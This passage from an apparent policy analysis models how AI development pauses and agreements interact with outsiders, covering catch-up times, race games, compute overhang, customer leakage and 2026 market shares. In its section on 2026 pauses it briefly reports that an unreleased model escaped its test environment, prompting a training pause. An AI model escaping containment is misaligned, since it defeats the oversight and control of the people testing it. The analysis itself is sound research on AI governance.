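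But a leader that moves this slowly has almost no time to respond to a problem. At half the old pace, its catch-up time falls from twelve months towards seven, and at a fifth of the old pace it falls towards zero. If the members then discovered a dangerous fault and wanted to stop completely, the outsider would catch up almost at once. Gan therefore treats keeping the lead and keeping time to respond as different aims. In a fuller version of his model, a leader that normally spends half its computing power on capability research could keep its lead while spending less than 1 per cent, but it would finish with no time to respond.

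### When the delay shrinks to nothing

The result in the example depends mostly on diffusion, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from the two lead times, and small changes in them change his estimate a lot. The table below shows when the same milestone would arrive if the members stopped for good. The first three rows keep the catch-up time at twelve months and use raw leads of four, six and eight months, which span the range Gan considers. The last two rows remove diffusion and then the gap.

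| Case | Raw lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) | Progress from diffusion | Outsider's pace after drawing level, compared with the old pace | Milestone arrives (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short raw lead | 4 | 12 | 94% | 6% | 112.8 | 106.8 |
| Worked example | 6 | 12 | 80% | 20% | 41.5 | 35.5 |
| Long raw lead | 8 | 12 | 58% | 42% | 26.4 | 20.4 |
| No diffusion | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 12 | 6 |
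| Outsider level with members | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 6 | 0 |

The delays in the first three rows differ by more than seven years, although the raw leads differ by only four months. The shorter raw lead produces the longer delay because it implies that the outsider is more dependent on the leaders. An outsider that is only four months behind but would still need a year to catch up must make very slow progress alone. The 41.5-month figure should therefore count as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

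With no diffusion, the outsider progresses only through its own research. It closes the gap in six months and continues at the old speed, so the members' stop delays every later milestone by exactly the raw lead. If an outsider is already level with the members and can progress without them, the frontier does not pause. The model may slightly underestimate the delay in this case, because developers at the same level also learn from one another, and one that continued alone would lose that help.

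These cases show why one strong holdout can matter more than several weak ones. How much time the agreement can gain depends on how far behind the nearest outsider is and how well it can work alone. An outsider with plenty of chips is a particular problem. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion catches up in 4.4 months.

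Members can also lengthen the catch-up time by guarding their work more closely. In that model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it to 13.3 months. The "no diffusion" row is consistent with this because it assumes that the outsider's own research is strong enough to make up for what it cannot copy, whereas better security reduces copying by an outsider whose own research is as weak as before.

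### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model holds the outsider's own research speed constant. But developers keep adding chips, and AI systems increasingly help with AI research, so an outsider that has caught up will not stay at a fifth of the old pace for years. In his fuller model, Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. If the outsider in the worked example doubled its research speed every year after catching up, the milestone would arrive after about 29 months instead of 41.5.

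The delay remains substantial in the fuller version. The leader there would normally need eighteen months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If it instead stops at the start for three years while the follower races, the follower overtakes it after a year. The leader still finishes first after restarting, but in month 39.6 rather than month 18. The follower takes so long because its own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same capability and date, a figure that Gan again derives from the assumed lead times.

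Those lead times are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which also supplies the eighteen-month climb. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress in this period and gives the eighteen months as an example. Its members may well have thought harder about the question than most people, but putting their guesses into a precise model does not make them more reliable.

The model also has only one follower. Several outsiders could copy one another after passing the members, and so move the frontier faster than any of them could alone. Diffusion may also be faster between companies in the same city than between countries, since engineers can change jobs without emigrating. Both points suggest a shorter delay when the outsiders are American companies. Gan also fixes the follower's programme in advance, so the follower cannot slow down or speed up in response to the leader.

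Measured lags are close to the raw lead in the example. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that a lag of three to six months might grow to nine, because American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese ones had lost access to rented chips. Other measures differ. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a US government agency placed a DeepSeek model eight months behind, although DeepSeek claimed rough parity. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* relays an estimate that is based on benchmark scores and cannot be converted into months.

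Nobody can observe how long other developers would take to catch up until a leader stops, so none of these figures measures it. The crackdown on distillation could give some indirect evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind once their developers can copy less, diffusion probably matters a good deal. But losing chips at the same time would also slow those developers, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

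### What a month of delay is worth

Because existing models remain dangerous during a pause, waiting has a cost as well as a benefit. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when waiting is worthwhile. Let m be the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard, A the total hazard still to come, and w the monthly hazard of the current model. A short pause then saves about

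mA − w

of cumulative hazard for each month it lasts. The first term is the protection gained for the future, and the second is the danger of standing still.

His scenario covers the same eighteen-month climb, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At the start, w is tiny and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a month's pause cuts the total hazard of 1.386 by about 0.117. By the end, the current model is already very dangerous, and little future hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer continues its usual amount of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. That point moves to month 16.7 if the freed computing power goes to safety research, and to month 14.8 if it all goes to customers. These dates assume that the developer resumes its old path at its old speed after the pause.

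In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. This result is not evidence that pauses work, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause with ordinary safety research would lower the risk to 40 per cent, the AI Futures Project's example of what strict risk limits might achieve. The model is more useful for comparing pause dates than for deciding whether safety research is productive enough to justify any pause.

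The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view on timing. It wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early, for similar reasons.

The disagreement depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. Gan tests both. If research becomes three times as productive over the climb, the best time to start a twelve-month pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless as capability rises, the best start moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, when less than a fifth of the climb in capability is complete. Waiting until then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 30 per cent for starting at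 once. The argument for waiting is therefore sound in principle, but in this scenario waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and waiting a few months too long would raise it by more than that. A late pause looks better if the danger continues after the climb ends, because what researchers learn just before the end can then still help reduce it.

The value of the extra time also depends on whether an outsider that overtakes the members has learned their safety methods. Gan assumes in his follower model that the outsider gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. So if an agreement gains its members a year of safety research but they keep the results secret, the most capable systems could end up with a developer that knows much less about safety.

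### Unused computing power

Critics of pauses often object that stopping research does not stop chip production. When the pause ends, developers will have far more computing power than when it began, and they may advance faster than they would have without a pause. People call this unused capacity a *compute overhang*.

The objection is right about the length of the delay. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research at any given level of capability. Suppose a developer that would otherwise reach the final milestone in eighteen months pauses for the first twelve, then puts its usual share of computing power back into research. By Gan's formulas, it reaches the milestone after about 23 months, so the year's pause causes a delay of only about five months.

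The kind of hazard determines whether the overhang also makes the climb more dangerous. Gan isolates the effect by assuming that safety researchers learn nothing. A one-year pause at the start then adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the early models remain in use. Afterwards, the developer moves through each later level faster and spends less time with each dangerous model, which removes 0.201. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A later pause adds more hazard because the models in use during it are more dangerous. With no learning, a twelve-month pause lowers risk only if it begins before about month 12.8, and a later one raises it.

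So the overhang can reduce risk, but this depends on Gan's doubtful assumption that step hazard is the same at any speed. The critics worry that fast steps are more dangerous. Testers need time to find the faults in one model before engineers use it to build the next, and a developer with four times the computing power might not give them that time. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger of advancing, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit. Gan acknowledges this possibility, which seems at least as plausible as his assumption.

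A better answer to the objection is that an agreement can limit what happens after the pause. Developers with more chips don't have to use them for capability research. After a year's growth in computing power, a developer could follow its original path at its original speed with one eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research and customers. The final milestone would then arrive a full year late. Ending a pause without such a limit makes the rush that critics fear more likely, and members will find the limit hardest to keep when an outsider has just caught up.

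Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whether or not there is a pause. If investors expect a long pause, they may pay for fewer data centres, which would make the overhang smaller. The AI Futures Project's proposals would weaken that effect, since they let companies keep earning money from existing models.

The AI Futures Project warns that even if a rule reserved all computing power for customers during a pause, companies might generate training data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A company could then resume training with better data and methods as well as more chips, so auditors who checked only for new training runs would overestimate how much time the pause had gained.

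## Whether outsiders slow down or speed up in response

Unlike the follower in Gan's model, a real developer would notice that its rivals had slowed and would reconsider its own pace. It might slow down because it faces less competitive pressure, or speed up because it now has a better chance of taking the lead.

Economists analyse such choices as games, usually by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Four models of AI developers use this approach or a similar one. Their results differ on whether restraint spreads, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what developers want, what they can see and how often they can change course.

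### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance that the AI causes no disaster equals that team's safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took.

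A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards rivals. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader stays in front only while overtaking is no better for the second team than losing, so its safety cannot exceed

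Δ / e.

Under full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of its rival can have a safety level of only 0.3 without losing its lead, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40 per cent.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On that scale, a developer can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution.

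| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the table, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. However, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners.

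The model contains no pledges, but its payoffs show how one might affect the risk. Suppose a member has a lead of 0.3 and faces a single outsider with full enmity. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the member commits unconditionally to a safety level of 0.5, the outsider can win with safety just under 0.2, so it does, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the member commits to 0.9 instead, the outsider can win with safety just under 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. A pledge therefore reduces the risk only if it is strong enough to leave the outsider little need to skimp on safety, and a weaker one can increase it. Even a strong pledge works only with one outsider, because two equally capable outsiders would keep undercutting each other until neither took any precautions.

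All these results depend on there being one winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival has done.

### Careful and careless developers in one market

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds. In each round a developer either takes precautions at a cost c or skips them and works s times as fast. The developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. With probability p, somebody exposes the unsafe developers (all of them at once, for simplicity), and they earn nothing in that round. If k of the N developers are safe, each safe one earns

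−c + (1 − p) b / (k + s(N − k)) + p b / k

and each unsafe one earns

(1 − p) s b / (k + s(N − k)).

The safe developers can stand for an agreement's members and the unsafe ones for outsiders. Suppose three of five developers are members, skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, the market is worth 10 a round, and precautions cost 1. If nobody exposes the outsiders, each of them earns 20/7, or 2.86, while each member earns 10/7 − 1, or 0.43. The outsiders would have earned only 2 each if the members had also skipped precautions, so the members' restraint makes skipping them more profitable.

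Outsiders and safe developers earn the same when the chance of exposure is about 0.51. But if one of the two outsiders started taking precautions, it would have to share the safe developers' part of the market with three others, so it would gain by switching only if the chance of exposure were above about 0.59.

An unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster of its own and lose everything. If there is no chance of exposure, an outsider expects to earn less than a member only when the chance of disaster exceeds 85 per cent.

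These sums leave out the prize for finishing the race first. An unsafe developer always finishes before a safe one, so a single outsider is enough to deprive every member of the prize. Han and colleagues mostly use a prize of 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, that would give each of the two outsiders in the example the equivalent of 100 a round, if it avoided disaster. An exposed outsider loses only its sales, so even certain exposure would not deter it from pursuing such a prize.

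The developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than calculate a best reply. In a short race with a speed advantage of 2, the developers as a group do better with precautions once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent. But copying favours precautions only above 83 per cent when two developers compete, and above 96 per cent when five do. Between 50 per cent and the higher threshold, they drift towards skipping precautions even though all of them would be better off taking them. This range widens with the number of developers because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, which then wins the race.

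Some developers in the model start out safe and stay safe only if everyone else was safe in the previous round. In a long race, their readiness to retaliate discourages unsafe behaviour when it is unlikely to be exposed. But one outsider that is always unsafe makes all of these developers unsafe from the second round onwards.

Han and colleagues tested whether restraint becomes more common when an outsider's disaster also hurts the members. They found almost no difference in short races and more unsafe development in long ones. A shared disaster reduces the earnings of careful developers too, so precautions look less successful to developers deciding whom to copy. The result depends on the assumption that developers imitate one another instead of looking ahead. The researchers also measure welfare only by developers' earnings, so their advice to encourage risk-taking in some races ignores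 harm to the public.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of this race on networks where a few developers had many more connections than the rest. Unsafe development became much rarer, which suggests that persuading a well-connected minority could change the behaviour of the whole population. When every developer had the same number of connections, the network had almost no effect. The simulated populations had at least 100 developers, so it is hard to know how much of this applies to the handful of developers at the frontier.

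### A leader that pauses while the follower races

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. The firms share a hazard that depends on how far the leader's capability is above a rising safety threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Firms can develop at a maximum speed of 1, and the threshold rises at a slower speed g.

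Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader chooses the best time, if any, to stop and wait for it. Once they are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as the threshold does. Whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

- **Low hazard, below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not. Even when both firms race, their profits grow fast enough to make up for the danger.
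- **Middle hazard, between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.** Both patterns are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down against a rival that never will only gives up its lead.
- **High hazard, above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is now so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

In an example from the middle range, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. The leader starts exactly at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and slows to the threshold's speed. If the rival also slows once it has caught up, both firms stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396, which is 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get by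 racing from the start, so it would race instead.

The follower races at first in both cases, so an outsider hurrying to close the gap is not evidence that the members' restraint has failed. How it behaves after catching up is much more informative, but members who have watched it race for months may not be willing to wait that long.

If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader in the pacing pattern never pauses, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain pacing at a much lower hazard. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are patient, because they give more weight to the greater hazards that come later in a race.

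The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. In practice, a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it, and assume that a rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm that breaks away can then race unseen for a period L and build a hidden lead of (1 − g)L. Even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, the firm that broke away keeps its lead and the extra profit.

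With a middle hazard, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough, whereas it can survive any lag at a high hazard and none at a low one. In the paper's formulas, a constant hazard of 0.9, the profit rates from the example and a discount rate of 3 give a longest tolerable lag of 0.61, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. These units do not translate into months, but the drop shows that when the danger is modest, firms need to see each other's progress almost as it happens.

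According to the paper, an embedded evaluator who reports on internal models would in effect shorten the lag. That is a good argument for Amodei's first step, but the paper's model gives both firms the same lag. If only members admit evaluators, an outsider can check that the members are pacing, but the members still cannot see what the outsider is building.

### Three laboratories and one prize

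Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a commercial prize and quantifies the result. Each of three equally capable laboratories chooses a share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to it throughout the *takeoff*, the climb to AI better than top human experts. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins the prize, and a laboratory that completes the takeoff earlier is more likely to win.

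Each laboratory compares the benefit of going slower with the cost. The benefit is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if that amount is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. A common rule that moves all the laboratories together has to meet only r, because somebody wins the prize at any speed.

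In Gan's main scenario, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A racing laboratory then accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, whereas under the common rule 0.25 points is enough. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, laboratories put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into research, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

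The racing figures are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent again come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed research share. From these inputs, the model estimates how much slower the laboratories would go if they chose their speed together.

It also shows what happens when only one laboratory slows down.

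| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share in response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint (50%) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one laboratory slows down here, its rivals also slow down, but only slightly. If one laboratory almost stops and its rivals don't respond, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 61 per cent, because each racing laboratory produces a third of the hazard. The rivals' partial slowdown lowers the chance by only four more points. They still run dangerous projects and compete with each other for the prize, and each still ignores most of the harm it might do to the other two.

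A small act of restraint could even make rivals speed up. When one laboratory holds back, the others become more likely to win. If the prize is very large, they slow down because they now have more to lose in a catastrophe. If it is smaller, they speed up, mainly because a little extra speed now improves their odds by more. With N laboratories, the threshold between these responses is a prize N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without winning. For three laboratories the multiple is 3, which is also the value in the main scenario, so very slight restraint there provokes almost no reaction. The multiple rises to 8 for four laboratories and 15 for five, so restraint is more likely to provoke a race when there are many competitors.

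Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord and concludes that it does not slow the race. The Accord leaves every company free to choose how much research it does, so going faster is as profitable as before. Its audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to work harder on safety. If all three laboratories had to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, leaving none for customers. With a common rule on research as well, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent.

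That 21-point fall is larger than the one achieved when a single laboratory almost stops, so the model gives more support to safety-only agreements than its conclusion about the Accord suggests. But the Accord requires no minimum spending on safety, and the calculation assumes that every laboratory complies. The model also doesn't account for how well auditors and board committees do their work.

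Instead of following a common rule, every laboratory could publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. The follower model instead implies that members should guard their work to gain time. But publishing removes the reason to race only among the developers that publish. An outsider that read the members' findings and kept its own secret would start faster and still have a private lead to compete for.

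The size of these effects depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, the laboratories do not choose the assumed research share, however strong the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but he argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

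The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule is also uncertain. Removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap. If the laboratories first had to count all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so neither figure is right by itself.

### When restraint spreads and when it backfires

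In the four models, the enmity, the market, the profit rates and the prize are invented or assumed rather than estimated from data on real developers. Testing the models would require data on how fast an outsider's research moved before and after its rivals slowed down. Until someone has that data, the models can show which facts about an outsider matter, but not what a particular company would do.

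A shared hazard gives an outsider its own reason to slow down if it looks ahead and believes the hazard is real. Fudenberg and Koh and Gan both assume that all developers know the danger and agree about it, but real developers do not. In the two-firm example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.4 will race, even if its rival is right that it is 0.9. Such an outsider may respond more to evidence of danger than to the members' example. A developer that copies whoever is doing best, as in the model of Han and colleagues, will not slow down because of a shared hazard.

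Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's, mostly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams learn who is strong before they make their only choice, so they can use the knowledge only to judge how much safety to skip. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can see that its rival has broken away and respond, and the prospect of that response deters both from doing so. Members of an agreement would therefore gain most from reports on whether each developer is keeping to the agreed pace. An evaluator could confirm this without publishing exactly how far ahead or behind each company is.

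An outsider that is far behind is less of a problem for members, although it is no more likely to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, it races until it catches up but adds no hazard in the meantime. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead also lets the leader take more precautions before a rival finds it worthwhile to take fewer. When an outsider is close, members have neither the period without added hazard nor the lead that allows more precautions. The worst case is several close outsiders, which may race one another even when the members have dropped out of the race.

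How outsiders respond depends most on how much they gain by coming first. A winner-takes-all prize most reliably leads them to speed up when others hold back. In the short races modelled by Han and colleagues, a single careless developer takes the whole prize. In Gan's model, doubling the importance of a head start raises every laboratory's research to its maximum. A very large prize may make a likely winner more cautious, as Gan's result on small acts of restraint suggests, but only if it can slow down without losing the prize.

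Members can change this by making defeat less bad for the outsider. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to include a promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. They find that the promise works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1, each developer pledges half the prize, and the developers value the donated half at 80 per cent of its worth. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3.

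Bova and colleagues propose that the promise take effect only when every competitor has signed, which lets a single holdout block it. Their payoffs suggest that this condition may be unnecessary. If only the leader makes the promise, the outsider still has less to fear from losing, and the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.5. But the outsider would have to believe the promise, and a developer that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to break it.

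## What outsiders gain in customers, staff and capital

An outsider can also grow because its rivals hold back. If a member delays a model, some of its customers will buy elsewhere. Researchers who want to work on the largest systems may leave too, and investors may follow them. Another buyer takes the chips the member no longer orders.

Climate economists call a similar problem carbon leakage. When only some countries tax emissions, steelmaking may move to countries that do not, and lower demand for fuel in the taxing countries makes it cheaper elsewhere. In an AI agreement, *leakage* is the share of the members' reduction in risky activity that outsiders offset by increasing their own.

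### How much leakage an agreement can stand

Suppose the members cut their risky activity by x units, each of which carried a hazard h. Outsiders then add Lx units, where L is leakage, and each of their units is r times as dangerous as a member's. The total hazard changes by

−hx + rhLx = −hx(1 − rL),

so it falls only while L is below 1/r. If outsiders are twice as dangerous per unit, the agreement still helps as long as less than half of the activity leaks. If they are five times as dangerous, the limit is a fifth. With leakage of 25 per cent, the agreement keeps half its intended benefit in the first case. In the second it does harm, and adds a quarter as much hazard as the members' cut was meant to remove.

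These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured r or L for AI developers. For comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote in its 2007 assessment that simulated leakage from the Kyoto Protocol was around 5 to 20 per cent in most economic models. Leakage could easily be higher in AI, since a company can change its software supplier much faster than a steelmaker can build a furnace abroad.

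The 1/r rule applies when members do less. A safeguard is different because it also makes the members' remaining activity safer. Say it cuts the members' hazard per unit by a fraction s but drives a share q of their business to outsiders. For every unit of hazard before the agreement, members now produce (1 − q)(1 − s) and outsiders add qr. The total falls only while

q < s / (r − 1 + s).

When outsiders are five times as dangerous as members were at the start, a safeguard that halves members' hazard reduces overall risk as long as less than a ninth of their business moves to outsiders. A safeguard that removes only a tenth of the hazard increases overall risk once about 2.4 per cent of the business moves, so a weak safeguard can do net harm even if it drives away few customers.

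Both formulas equate lost business with lost risky activity, which exaggerates the problem. A shop that moves its customer-service chatbot to an outsider adds almost no immediate danger. The danger grows if the outsider spends the extra income on frontier research, or if the customer wanted help that the member's safeguards blocked. A customer who moves from one member to another causes no leakage.

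### What keeps customers and chips in place

Replacing the AI model in a working application often takes weeks of extra engineering. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said their company had made such a replacement within the past year. Among these, 70 per cent said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 per cent said it took more than a month, and 13 per cent called it almost effortless.

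Few customers will probably move existing applications to an outsider over a delay of two or three weeks, because switching could take longer than waiting. After a long delay, the effort of switching hurts the member, because a customer that has spent a month moving out has little reason to return quickly.

Contracts do much less to keep customers. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, by the business-spending company Ramp, describes enterprise deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as not particularly restrictive. Anthropic's revenue also depends largely on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a customer can leave gradually by sending fewer requests.

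More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which draws on the prospectus for the company's public share sale. A six-month delay would give a rival with a newer model a chance at most of those sales, though many customers would carry on with Anthropic's older model.

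Chips would move to outsiders more slowly. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and Yeni Şafak notes that the company must pay whatever happens to its business. A developer with commitments like these would probably use its idle chips for safety research or to serve customers. Outsiders would gain later, when members placed smaller orders. If chip factories were already at full capacity, nearly every chip that members declined would go to another buyer, though often to a business with no plans to train a frontier model. Export controls also limit what Chinese developers can buy.

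Some competitors already supply each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic slowed down and let the deal lapse, SpaceXAI could train its own models on those machines. While the deal lasts, Anthropic uses the machines but pays SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which could buy many more machines.

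### Market shares during the pauses of 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments that summer. In September, OpenAI paused training again, released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its cyber features, and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No agreement required any of these steps, so they are evidence about what a single company loses through restraint, and only indirectly about agreements.

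The table gives the share of American businesses using Ramp that paid each developer. The figures come from Ramp's September update and the following month's update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The August row and SpaceXAI's September share are calculated backwards from the monthly changes.

| Month (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXAI | Any AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
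| August | 43.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.1% | 55.9% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% | 56.8% |

OpenAI gained more share than either rival in September, right after its first pause and during its second. In October its share did not change while SpaceXAI's rose by 2.2 points, which looks more like leakage. SpaceXAI signed the Accord, but the Accord sets no pace, so SpaceXAI is in the same position as an outsider when OpenAI pauses. However, spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1 per cent that month, against 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's. Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, attributes SpaceXAI's rise to its coding product, a popular consumer agent and a lot of computing power, and doesn't mention its rivals' pauses.

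SpaceXAI's new customers may not have left another developer. The three developers' shares for October add up to 91.7 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for AI, so many of those customers paid two or three developers.

A training pause is also very hard to detect in sales figures because it does not change what is on sale. Customers notice only if the next model arrives late, perhaps months afterwards. The autumn figures are therefore too early to show how much the pauses hurt sales, and the lack of a visible effect is not good evidence that the harm is small.

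OpenAI's recovery had begun before it paused. Four days after the August announcement, Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, relayed Ramp's finding that OpenAI was already growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers. OpenAI says its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose by 70 per cent in the third quarter. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, credits the jump to the model GPT-5.6 Sol and the product ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's figures call for caution, because in September it gave investors an annualised figure of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

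Anthropic did lose ground, with its quarterly revenue growth falling from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, when it took in $16.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Among some 120,000 companies that used both developers' tools, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. The article gives cost as a main reason, but also says some users balked at the guardrails on Anthropic's powerful Fable 5 model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames unpopular models, strong competition from Astra and a requirement that Anthropic store Fable users' data for 30 days.

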